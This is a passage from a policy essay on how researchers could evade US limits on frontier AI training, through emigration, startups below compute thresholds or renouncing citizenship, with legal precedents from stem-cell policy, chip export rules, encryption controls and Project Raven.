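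Two of its terms, "fund" and "circumvent", could still affect work elsewhere. A New York investor who funds a laboratory in Paris provides the money from US soil, so a court could treat the payment as domestic conduct even if the laboratory's own work was lawful. The summary includes penalties for attempts to circumvent the pause as well as attempts to violate it, so a US company that moved a banned run to Norway while its managers directed it from California would be an obvious target. The case against an engineer who took a job in Norway would be much weaker, and US courts usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

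The summary leaves unclear how far "circumvent" extends and whether US citizens would still be bound abroad. Both would depend on the wording of the bill itself, S. 5493. Congress could extend the law's reach abroad with one sentence, either by copying the nuclear statute's "inside or outside" formula or by naming US persons, as Senator Josh Hawley's S. 321 does for AI work in China.

### Narrower limits on frontier developers

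The FRONTIER Act would mainly require developers to disclose information, but it also includes a power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, the bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and requires these developers to report on their models and serious incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also need annual independent audits. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which only about five companies reach.

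Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding of risk. Without renewal, the two orders would last four and a half months in total, and few researchers would emigrate over a break that short. They might be able to find work in the same city, because an order against one company's model would leave its rivals free to continue and to hire.

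Amodei's proposal would come closer to a general slowdown, though he regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh reports that the legislation Amodei outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Those companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The government could also block a training run, and companies could not proceed with models that crossed set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

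Parekh describes the last two elements together as close to a licence to train. His account of the outline gives no figure for computing power, and Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. An earlier Anthropic draft apparently set the line at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced an October post in which David Sacks objected to that draft because he thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

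Other designs would restrict how companies use their computing power. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed that the government could first make companies use all of it to serve customers. A later rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies would have to publish, or allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. They argue that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker US models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. That argument depends partly on researchers staying in the US, since those who emigrate take their general methods with them.

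### What a threshold leaves to startups

A computing threshold can be expressed in money. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that companies commonly rent, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a 90-day run would work out as follows:

| Chips | Operations | Rent | Sanders and Casar's pause (10^25) | FRONTIER Act, July version (10^26) |
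|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 × 10^24 | $9 million | Outside | Outside |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | $43 million | Covered | Outside |
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | $216 million | Covered | Covered |

Many startups could afford the smallest run, and a well-funded one could afford the second. Neither threshold would stop a few researchers from leaving a frontier laboratory, renting 2,000 chips and training a model the next month. They could not lawfully repeat their old employer's largest runs, so at first the startup would be only a partial exit.

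The 2,000-chip startup would become a better option over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The researchers who left would be the people best placed to find more. In a 2024 analysis of language models built between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations when a law passes would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later, which is within the startup's reach. A fixed threshold would then permit some of the work it once prohibited.

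Congress could lower the number regularly, but that would catch more ordinary companies, which is Sacks's complaint. A capability threshold does not go out of date in the same way, but somebody has to measure capability, and a startup may not know it has crossed the line until training is done. Sanders and Casar's ban on precursor traits has no minimum size, so it would make the startup exit much riskier than one would expect from their figure of 10^25, especially for founders who plan to automate AI research.

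### A limit in one state

States could act before Congress does. California and New York already require large developers to disclose how they manage risk. Parekh reports that Amodei intends his principles to apply to state and foreign legislation too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal bill, and agrees with him.

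A researcher could escape a California limit on training far more easily than a federal one. Reno, Nevada, is about four hours' drive from San Francisco, and Austin and Seattle have large technology industries. Even Jun could move to any of these cities once an employer there sponsored him.

California's courts apply their own presumption that state law does not reach conduct outside the state. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), three Oracle instructors who lived elsewhere claimed overtime pay. The state's Supreme Court held that California's overtime rules covered the days they worked in California, but that the state's unfair competition law did not cover their overtime in other states. By the same reasoning, a California ban on developing a model would probably cover engineers working in San Francisco but not those who had moved to Reno.

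A state can extend its reach by setting conditions on what is sold there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms are in other states. California might likewise ban the sale of models whose developers had not followed its rules. Few companies would want to lose Californian customers, but the ban would not apply to a laboratory in Texas that used a model only for its own research.

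### Prospects in 2027

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Parekh reports that Democrats will control both chambers and that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. This improves the prospects of the Sanders and Casar bill since September, when Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

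A general pause still looks unlikely. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and if the president vetoes a bill, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call reported that even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, wanted something more measured. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's milder plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic.

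Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly improves itself, and he thinks it might win over some Republicans. Bills that would let the government block particular models have more support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before release, but that requirement by itself would let researchers keep building models inside the laboratory.

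### The stem-cell precedent

The United States has limited a field of research on its own soil before, and scholars measured what happened. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. These cells can grow into almost any tissue. The policy did not ban any research, and scientists could still create new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from anything the federal government paid for.

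The best-known departure came before the decision. In July 2001, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he was moving to Cambridge in England, where he expected public support for his work. Britain had widened the permitted uses of embryo research earlier that year. His case suggests that the threat of a limit can be enough to make a researcher with a good alternative leave, but it cannot show how many others followed.

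In a 2006 study in *Nature Biotechnology*, Aaron Levine found that US stem-cell scientists received more job offers from abroad than biomedical scientists in less contested fields. Foreign institutions had evidently seen an opportunity to recruit them, but the study does not establish that large numbers accepted.

Research output is a better measure of the damage. In 2012 Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to early papers in the field to estimate that US scientists produced 35 to 40% less follow-on research than they would have without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. It shrank afterwards as researchers at elite US universities, and those with foreign collaborators, found ways to continue, many of them without emigrating.

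California then gave stem-cell researchers who wanted better support somewhere to go within the United States, so they no longer had to consider Cambridge, England, or Singapore. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research over about ten years. The National Institutes of Health spent roughly $24 million on human embryonic stem cells that year. Lawsuits held up most of the state's money until 2007.

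An AI statute with criminal penalties would leave researchers far fewer options at home than the 2001 stem-cell policy did. Stem-cell scientists could still use private money, but the statute would also cover privately funded work, which includes most of what frontier laboratories do. No state could lawfully fund a training run that federal law prohibited. Foreign collaboration would be harder too, since the American half of a joint project would itself be illegal. These differences suggest that a ban would push more people abroad than the 2001 policy did. However, the need for computing power would make it harder to leave. Pedersen needed a well-equipped laboratory, whereas a frontier researcher needs a foreign employer with tens of thousands of chips. Congress could also restrict the supply of those chips, as Sanders proposed in a separate bill on data centres. According to LegisLetter's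 *S. 4214*, that bill would bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable rules.

### Who could still do the work

Suppose Congress forbids training runs above 10^26 operations in the United States for two years and adds nothing about conduct abroad.

Ruth can no longer continue her work by moving to a rival laboratory, which was her easiest option under a voluntary pause. She can join a startup that trains smaller models, or move abroad and keep working on the largest ones. Because this law does not depend on citizenship, she could take a job in London, Paris, Abu Dhabi or Beijing without breaking it, although rules on exporting technology could still restrict what she does there. She would also have to be abroad while doing the work, so she could not direct a training run from San Francisco during a long visit home.

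Kavita has the same choices, but leaving could put her green card at risk. Before she leaves, she can apply for a re-entry permit, which normally lets a permanent resident stay away for up to two years without losing that status because of the absence alone. This ban also lasts two years, so if Congress extended it, she might have to choose between the work and her green card.

Jun may have little time to decide. If his employer closes his team and dismisses him, the 60-day limit on finding a new sponsor applies here too, and no US company could offer him work on the largest training runs. He would need a British visa to work in his employer's London office. The law applies regardless of nationality, but it would make Beijing more attractive to him because he needs no visa there.

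Owen can stay in London, but his work may have to change. If his team trains its models on servers in Texas, the ban stops that training. The team could continue on servers in Norway, as long as its San Francisco colleagues took no part and the law did not also cover US companies' foreign subsidiaries. Of the four, only Owen might be able to continue the restricted work without changing employer or country.

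## Rules that follow US citizens and residents abroad

A ban that applies only on US soil leaves frontier researchers free to do the same work in London or Beijing. Congress could extend the ban to US citizens and residents wherever they are. The United States has used rules of this kind for nuclear technology, encryption, hacking and chips, and frontier researchers might respond much as the people under those rules did.

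### Congress's power over citizens abroad

US citizens who live abroad still owe allegiance to the United States and must obey the laws that Congress applies to them there. The Supreme Court held this in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive who had moved to France in 1924, ignored two subpoenas to testify in a US criminal trial, and a court in Washington fined him $30,000 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the fines. It said that whether a given statute covers citizens abroad is a question of how to interpret the statute, "not of legislative power".

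Courts still presume that a statute applies only within the United States, but Congress can override that presumption with a few words. The court also found no conflict with international law, which lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad. That reasoning rests on allegiance, so it fits Ruth better than Kavita, who is an Indian citizen. US rules usually cover permanent residents anyway, and the government can pressure them by threatening their green cards.

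The fines were easy to collect because Blackmer had left property in the United States, which the court had ordered seized. Getting him back was harder, and he stayed in Europe until 1949.

### Who counts as a US person

According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, the export rules add "protected individuals" to the usual citizens, permanent residents and US companies. Protected individuals are mainly refugees and people with asylum. The regulations also count anyone who is physically in the country. Other rules draw the line elsewhere:

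| Rule | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules, including the 2022 chip rule | Citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals anywhere; anyone else while in the US | US companies and their foreign branches |
| S. 321, a Senate bill on AI work with China | Citizens and permanent residents anywhere | US companies, universities and research institutes, and any company a US person controls |
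| Nuclear assistance rule | Anyone subject to US jurisdiction | US companies, and foreign subsidiaries they control |
| Limits on former intelligence staff | Anyone who held a designated post | None |

While Jun lives in San Francisco, he counts as a US person under the export rules, but he would not count as one under S. 321.

### S. 321, the nearest draft for AI researchers

Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on 29 January 2025, the same week that a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee that day, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it within weeks.

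Its central clause would forbid a US person to intentionally carry out AI research or development in any of these circumstances:

- inside China, including Hong Kong and Macau;
- for, on behalf of or in collaboration with a Chinese "entity of concern";
- for, on behalf of or in collaboration with a Chinese national who works for such an entity.

The definition of "entity of concern" covers every Chinese university, research institute and company, along with the government, the Communist Party and the army. A company counts if it is incorporated, based or mainly listed in China. The definition also covers some subsidiaries and branches, so a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore might well count too.

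Under this clause, Ruth could not join Moonshot, work in Beijing for an American employer, or write a paper from San Francisco with a professor at Tsinghua University. A companion clause would stop her from passing research information to a Chinese entity or its staff, so she could no longer send Jun her results if he went home to join Moonshot.

The bill has no threshold, and it defines AI so broadly that any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions" would qualify. A student project would fall under the same ban as a frontier training run. The bill's purpose is to separate the American and Chinese AI industries, regardless of how fast either advances. A slowdown law could borrow its definition of a US person but would need its own definition of the restricted work.

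An individual who broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $1 million, and an organisation up to $100 million. Both would forfeit any federal licence, contract, grant or public benefit, and lose access to federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for three times its losses and a further civil fine. The research ban carries no prison term, but a separate section bans the export of AI technology or intellectual property, including trade secrets, to China. Violations of that section carry the penalties in the main export control statute, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Ruth might therefore be fined for taking a job in Beijing, and could go to prison if she took her employer's secret training method with her.

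Another section would bar US persons from holding an interest in a Chinese AI company that assists the military, helps develop surveillance or is involved in human rights abuses. This would make some Chinese job offers that include shares less attractive, even to someone who found a way around the research ban.

The immigration clause adds the research offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law. A conviction for one of these makes a non-citizen deportable and bars them from becoming a US citizen. Kavita would therefore risk deportation as well as a fine. Ruth would keep her citizenship, because the Supreme Court held in *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967) that Congress cannot take it from someone who does not want to give it up.

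The bill does not mention employers in the Gulf or in allied countries. If it became law, Ruth could still join Mistral in Paris or a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, provided she stayed out of any joint project with a Chinese partner. This would be a large gap if Congress wanted to slow frontier AI as a whole.

### The 2022 chip rule

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China's chip industry. The rules took effect in stages over two weeks and included limits on what US persons could do to help develop or produce certain high-performance chips in China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Without a licence, an American engineer could no longer support an advanced Chinese chip plant, even using equipment and knowledge that had never been in the United States.

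Before the chip rule, the same regulation already restricted US persons who helped with weapons of mass destruction or, from 2021, with Chinese military intelligence. The bureau built the chip rule on the weapons provisions by declaring that work on advanced chips could support such weapons. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, therefore went a little too far in calling the rule the first time that export controls on China had extended to people.

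The bureau might try the same argument for frontier AI without waiting for Congress. In May 2025 it warned that US persons could need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese companies if they knew the models were meant for weapons or military intelligence. A general ban on joining Chinese laboratories would extend the argument much further, and somebody would certainly challenge it in court.

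Chinese companies reacted to the chip rule within days. At the time, 43 Americans held senior posts at 16 of them, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Jeong's *What about US export controls*. Naura, a chip-equipment maker in Beijing, told its American engineers to stop research and development at once, Pan reported in *Tech war*. Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022) reported that the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, and that several had already gone.

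Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* reports that some of those employees had been central to YMTC's advances in memory chips. Other firms negotiated departures and withdrew job offers from people who refused to give up their US passports. "You either give up your citizenship or quit your job," one executive said. American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese plants, and the Dutch company ASML told its US-based staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers.

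These accounts depend heavily on unnamed insiders, and nobody appears to have published a total of how many people left. It is also hard to tell how much the departures hurt, because the same package cut off equipment the plants needed. Still, companies that had no duty to obey US law sidelined their American staff strikingly fast, before the US government had prosecuted anyone.

They also seem to have gone further than the rule required. Its current text, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licence to deliver certain items to an advanced Chinese plant, to authorise such a delivery, or to service the items there. These items can include technology, so an engineer who passes on know-how may need a licence, which the bureau will normally refuse. But the rule exempts clerical work, and it does not forbid Americans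 to be employed by a Chinese company. It also exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority stake in the employer. A general counsel who is unsure what the rule allows will often find it easier to move the employee.

### What happened at AMEC

The Shanghai company Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which makes machines that etch circuits into silicon, is the best example of how individuals adjusted. Two naturalised US citizens, Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, resigned from its board, citing personal reasons. Huang left the company, but Du stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. Two more US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later came off the company's list of core technical personnel, which shrank from nine people to seven.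 Both remained employees, as Shen reported in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*, and AMEC said the change would not significantly harm its research.

AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, instead escaped the rules by giving up his US citizenship. Born in Beijing, he spent two decades in Silicon Valley and became a US citizen before founding AMEC in 2004. The company's annual reports listed him as American for 2022 and Chinese for 2024, according to zhangxinyue's *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (2025). In January 2026 he disclosed that he would sell about 7% of his AMEC shares to pay taxes connected with the change, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

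Yin's filing gave a reason for selling shares but not for changing nationality. The timing suggests the chip rule prompted the change, but eminent scientists had made the same move before the rule existed. Chen's *Award-winning scientists give up US nationality to become Chinese citizens* had reported years earlier on the physicist Yang Chen-ning and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, both born in China. Whatever Yin's motive, the rule no longer applies to him unless he visits the United States. AMEC's revenue rose by 44% in the first half of 2025.

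### A list of permitted countries

The chip rule lists the places where Americans may not help. The nuclear rule, Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, instead requires anyone subject to US jurisdiction to have the Energy Department's authorisation before assisting any foreign nuclear programme, in person or remotely. For most civilian reactor work, the department has authorised assistance to a list of countries in advance. When it rewrote the rule in 2015, the list included Britain, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, but not China, India or Saudi Arabia. For the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment, a person needs specific permission whatever the destination.

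Congress could copy this structure for AI. Americans could do ordinary AI work in any listed country, but training runs above the threshold would need individual approval everywhere, as enrichment does. Such a law would keep Americans from avoiding a slowdown by moving to the Gulf or allied countries, which S. 321 does not prevent. It would not interfere with most of the industry.

Prosecutors have used the nuclear rule against a recruiter. Allen Ho, a naturalised US citizen and nuclear engineer, hired American specialists to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company without the department's permission. He pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Agents were able to arrest Ho in Atlanta because he had come to the United States. A recruiter who sought out frontier researchers for a Chinese laboratory but stayed in China would run little risk of arrest.

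### Project Raven

The best-documented case of Americans selling restricted skills to a Gulf employer concerns hacking. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help build its electronic intelligence service. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes how CyberPoint obtained a State Department licence and staffed the project with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. The licence allowed surveillance work for the Emirates but prohibited targeting Americans.

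In late 2015 an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over the project. Some of the Americans left, but others stayed even though CyberPoint had warned them that they would need a new licence. Those who stayed helped the Emirates break into phones without the owners doing anything. Journalists and disgruntled former staff exposed the project from 2017 onwards.

In September 2021 three of the managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled criminal charges under export and computer fraud laws. They agreed to pay a combined $1,685,000, according to HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*. They also accepted limits on their future employment. In return, the government agreed to drop the charges after three years of good conduct. Gericke was by then a former US citizen, but giving up citizenship does not erase liability for earlier offences.

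Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, thought the settlement extraordinarily lenient and attributed it to the difficulty of proving intent, since export crimes require proof that defendants knew they were breaking the law. The three defendants could have argued that they had done similar work at CyberPoint and believed it was legal, and many of their colleagues had done the same work without being charged. A frontier researcher could use much the same defence in the first years of a new AI rule, especially if the rule has a technical threshold.

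Congress responded in 2022 by barring people in designated intelligence posts from taking security-related work for any foreign government, or for a company it largely controls or finances, for 30 months after they leave. For China, Russia and four other countries, the ban is permanent. The head of the person's old agency can waive the restriction for up to five years at a time, and a wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

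This design has an advantage over the US-person rules because it depends on the job someone held. If it applied to frontier laboratories, it would cover Jun as well as Ruth, and prosecutors would have to prove only where a person now worked. Much of what a researcher knows would also be out of date by the end of a 30-month delay. But intelligence staff work for the state and receive written notice of the restriction when they take the post. Frontier researchers accepted jobs at private companies with no such condition, and Jun could ignore the law once he was in Beijing.

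### Giving up citizenship

Vince Cate, an American programmer, moved to the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1994. The United States then treated strong encryption software much as it treated weapons, and its rules forbade Americans to help foreigners develop it. In October 1995, Cate invited other programmers to write encryption software in Anguilla, where his company could sell it. In their exchange *Re: Anguilla Cypherpunks Meeting* (1995), the law professor Michael Froomkin replied that for a US person this was as much a violation as doing it at home, and Cate answered that he was "so far" still a US citizen.

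Three years later he bought citizenship of Mozambique for about $5,000 and flew to the US consulate in Barbados to renounce his own. He was starting a company to make electronic payment software. *Encryption Expert Says U.S. Laws Led to Renouncing of Citizenship* (Wayner, 1998) reports that he would have broken US law just by supervising the foreigners who wrote the encryption code, even though he wrote none of it himself. A lawyer who negotiated export licences told Wayner that renouncing was probably unnecessary, because the government was lenient with financial software and would likely have granted a licence after some months.

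Cate's renunciation was slow. In *My citizenship renunciation made difficult* (1998), he complained that the State Department had rejected one of his forms as out of date and wanted him to fly to Barbados again. After he lost his citizenship, the United States refused him visas to visit his family and to accompany his wife to kidney surgery in the US Virgin Islands. *FC exile finds home as Caribbean Brit* (2005) reports that he became a British citizen that year, partly in the hope of travelling there without a visa. The United States had relaxed the rules he escaped in January 2000, about 16 months after his trip to Barbados, and by 2005 they were largely gone.

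Renunciation is normally permanent, so a researcher considering it because of a two-year AI ban would face the same mismatch. Renouncing requires an interview with a US official abroad, and anyone who does not want to become stateless also needs a second nationality. Yin could recover the nationality he was born with, but Ruth has only her US citizenship. Several Caribbean states sell citizenship, usually for $200,000 or more, and the Emirates can naturalise scientists whom officials nominate.

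Tax is the other obstacle. The United States treats people with a net worth of $2 million or more as if they had sold everything they own the day before they left. Suppose Ruth holds shares in her employer worth $5 million that were worth $1 million when she received them. After an exemption of about $900,000, she would pay 23.8% tax on the remaining gain of $3.1 million, or roughly $740,000. She would eventually owe much of this anyway, but if the shares are not publicly traded, she may have no easy way to raise the cash.

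Chinese chip executives raised similar objections in 2022. Pandaily reported that when a lawyer pointed out they could avoid the rule by renouncing citizenship or changing their duties, several replied that nobody with a family and assets in the United States could do that overnight. Evidence from AMEC suggests that changing duties was more common.

Kavita can give up her green card by mailing a form to the immigration service. The exit tax applies to her only if she has been a permanent resident in at least eight of the past 15 years.

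### Catching people who ignore the rule

Prosecutors need evidence and, in most cases, the defendant. Employment is fairly easy to prove, since researchers sign papers and update their online profiles, but it is harder to prove the size of a training run inside a Beijing laboratory. A ban on working for particular employers, as in S. 321, is therefore easier to enforce abroad than a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations.

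The United States has no extradition treaty with China, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Its treaties with Britain and France generally require that the conduct be a crime in both the United States and the other country. Until Britain limited the same training runs, a British court would have no reason to extradite a researcher to the United States for working on one.

Researchers who want to visit the United States to see their parents or attend a conference are more exposed to arrest. In April 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American who lived in Singapore and worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave a talk in North Korea on the technology after the State Department had refused him permission to go. Federal agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November, and a judge later sentenced him to 63 months in prison for conspiring to violate sanctions. Prosecutors said he had looked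 into buying another citizenship. Few frontier researchers would accept even a well-paid job if it meant never returning to the United States. The threat is much weaker for those who have already decided to settle in China for good.

The rule has the most force over people with strong ties to the United States, who were the least likely to leave. It has no force over Chinese citizens who return to China, and they are among the easiest researchers for a Chinese laboratory to recruit.

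### The civil-liberties objection

Many people would find it wrong for a government to tell private citizens what research they may do in another country. These citizens have broken no promise to the state, and the host country may welcome the work. Cate framed this complaint as one about the freedom to leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, protects the right to leave one's own country but permits limits for national security.

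The burden of a US-person rule might also fall mainly on Americans of Chinese origin, because they receive most of the offers from Chinese employers. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against the transfer of technology to China. Gordon recounts that prosecutors charged the MIT professor Gang Chen in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022, citing a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin unfairly. In 2021, more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up US affiliations, 22% more than the year before. If a US-person rule added to that hostility, it could drive away researchers who would otherwise stay.

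Supporters can reply that the rule concerns conduct and applies to Ruth whatever her ancestry. US law already applies to citizens abroad when they bribe foreign officials or trade with sanctioned governments. Supporters can also argue that a training run dangerous enough to be a crime in San Francisco is no safer in Paris, and that a ban anyone could avoid by leaving the country would be unfair to those who stayed and complied.

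That reply is persuasive for a law that restricts the same work everywhere, but much less so for S. 321, under which a modest project would be lawful in San Francisco and an offence in Shanghai. A rule with a high threshold, an expiry date and a workable licence procedure would be easier to defend and would give researchers less reason to irreversibly give up their US citizenship.

### The exits left to the four researchers

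Suppose, as before, that Congress bans training runs above 10^26 operations for two years, but that the ban now also applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they work.

Ruth loses the foreign options she had when the ban applied only inside the United States. She may not work on a training run above the threshold in London, Paris, Abu Dhabi or Beijing. She can still join a startup that trains smaller models, or take a foreign job that involves only work below the threshold. Renouncing her citizenship would exempt her future work from the ban, but she would need another passport first, and the ban might expire before she had one. If Congress passed something like S. 321 instead, she would be barred only from working in China or for Chinese employers.

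Kavita is in the same position while she keeps her green card. She can surrender it, fly to London on a British work visa and lawfully join a frontier laboratory there. She would be giving up her life in California, since she would have to start again to regain permanent residence. She should surrender the card before starting the restricted work, because an offence committed as a US person would still be an offence after she gave up the card.

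Jun cannot do the work in San Francisco, where the ban covers everyone. Once he leaves, it no longer applies to him. Beijing remains the easiest destination, but he can also go to London or Abu Dhabi if an employer there sponsors him. Extending the ban to US persons has affected him only in that Ruth and Kavita may no longer help him with the work, wherever they are.

Owen is not a US person, so he can keep working on the project in London if the law allows his employer to run it there. Any Americans in his office would have to leave the project. In the 1990s, Sun Microsystems and the web-server company C2Net dealt with the encryption rules by opening foreign offices and hiring local programmers. A laboratory in the same position would have strong reason to recruit more people who, like Owen, are not US persons.

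## Rules that follow technical knowledge

A rule that follows US citizens abroad does not apply to Owen in London, or to Jun once he returns to Beijing. But both learned much of what they know inside a US company, and US law can restrict where that knowledge goes even when it cannot stop them from taking a job. Export controls restrict certain technical information for national security reasons, regardless of who owns it. Trade-secret law protects the former employer, and it applies even between two companies in the same country.

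### How a conversation becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, cover technology as well as goods. Technology here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. It can be a drawing, a manual or a spoken explanation, and it can reach a foreigner in several ways:

- Export. Ruth emails a controlled design from San Francisco to Owen in London, or explains it to him when she visits.
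- Re-export. Owen forwards the design to a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. Technology from the United States stays under US rules wherever it goes, so he may need an American licence even though he is British and has never left London.
- Deemed export. Ruth explains the design to Jun in San Francisco, which counts as an export to China.
- Deemed re-export. Owen explains the design to a French colleague in the London office, which counts as a re-export to France.

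The deemed-export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, assigns a person to their "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If Jun became a permanent resident of Britain, sharing technical knowledge with him would count as an export to Britain. Kavita has a green card, so she is not a foreign person under this rule. While Jun is in San Francisco, he counts as a US person under the chip rule but as a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

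Most technical information needs no licence. The bureau requires one mainly for technology on its control list, which does not currently include frontier AI models as such. Unlisted technology can go to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, certain military users or companies on a blacklist called the Entity List. The bureau added the Chinese model developer Zhipu to that list in January 2025. An American who joined Zhipu would need a licence to explain an unpublished training method there, but would not normally need one to explain it in Paris.

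If a licence is needed, the employer applies separately for each person and submits a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might leak. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the officials decide. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that nationals of partner countries can receive some technology under standing exceptions, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

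### What anyone may share

These rules don't cover published information. If a method appears in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website, Ruth can teach it to anyone in Beijing, though the separate rules on US persons still apply. The rules generally don't cover published model weights either. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are released.

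The regulations also exclude fundamental research, meaning scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. University research often qualifies, but work on an unreleased frontier model rarely does because the staff have promised to keep it confidential.

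That condition also matters under the stricter rules for military technology. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project whose terms restricted foreign access. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

The exclusion for published information leaves a large gap in a slowdown's restrictions. Once a laboratory publishes a training method, the rules no longer restrict that knowledge for anyone who already had it, including the staff of laboratories that kept it secret.

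### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these rules to a frontier model. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which only selected cybersecurity partners could use. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to release either version to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for all customers.

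The order also covered the company's own noncitizen staff, except permanent residents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists "foreign national Anthropic employees" among the people it had to shut out. A rumour spread that the researcher Andrej Karpathy could not use his own employer's models, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explains that he holds a green card. If Jun and Kavita had worked at Anthropic, only Jun would have lost access that evening.

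Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public consultation.

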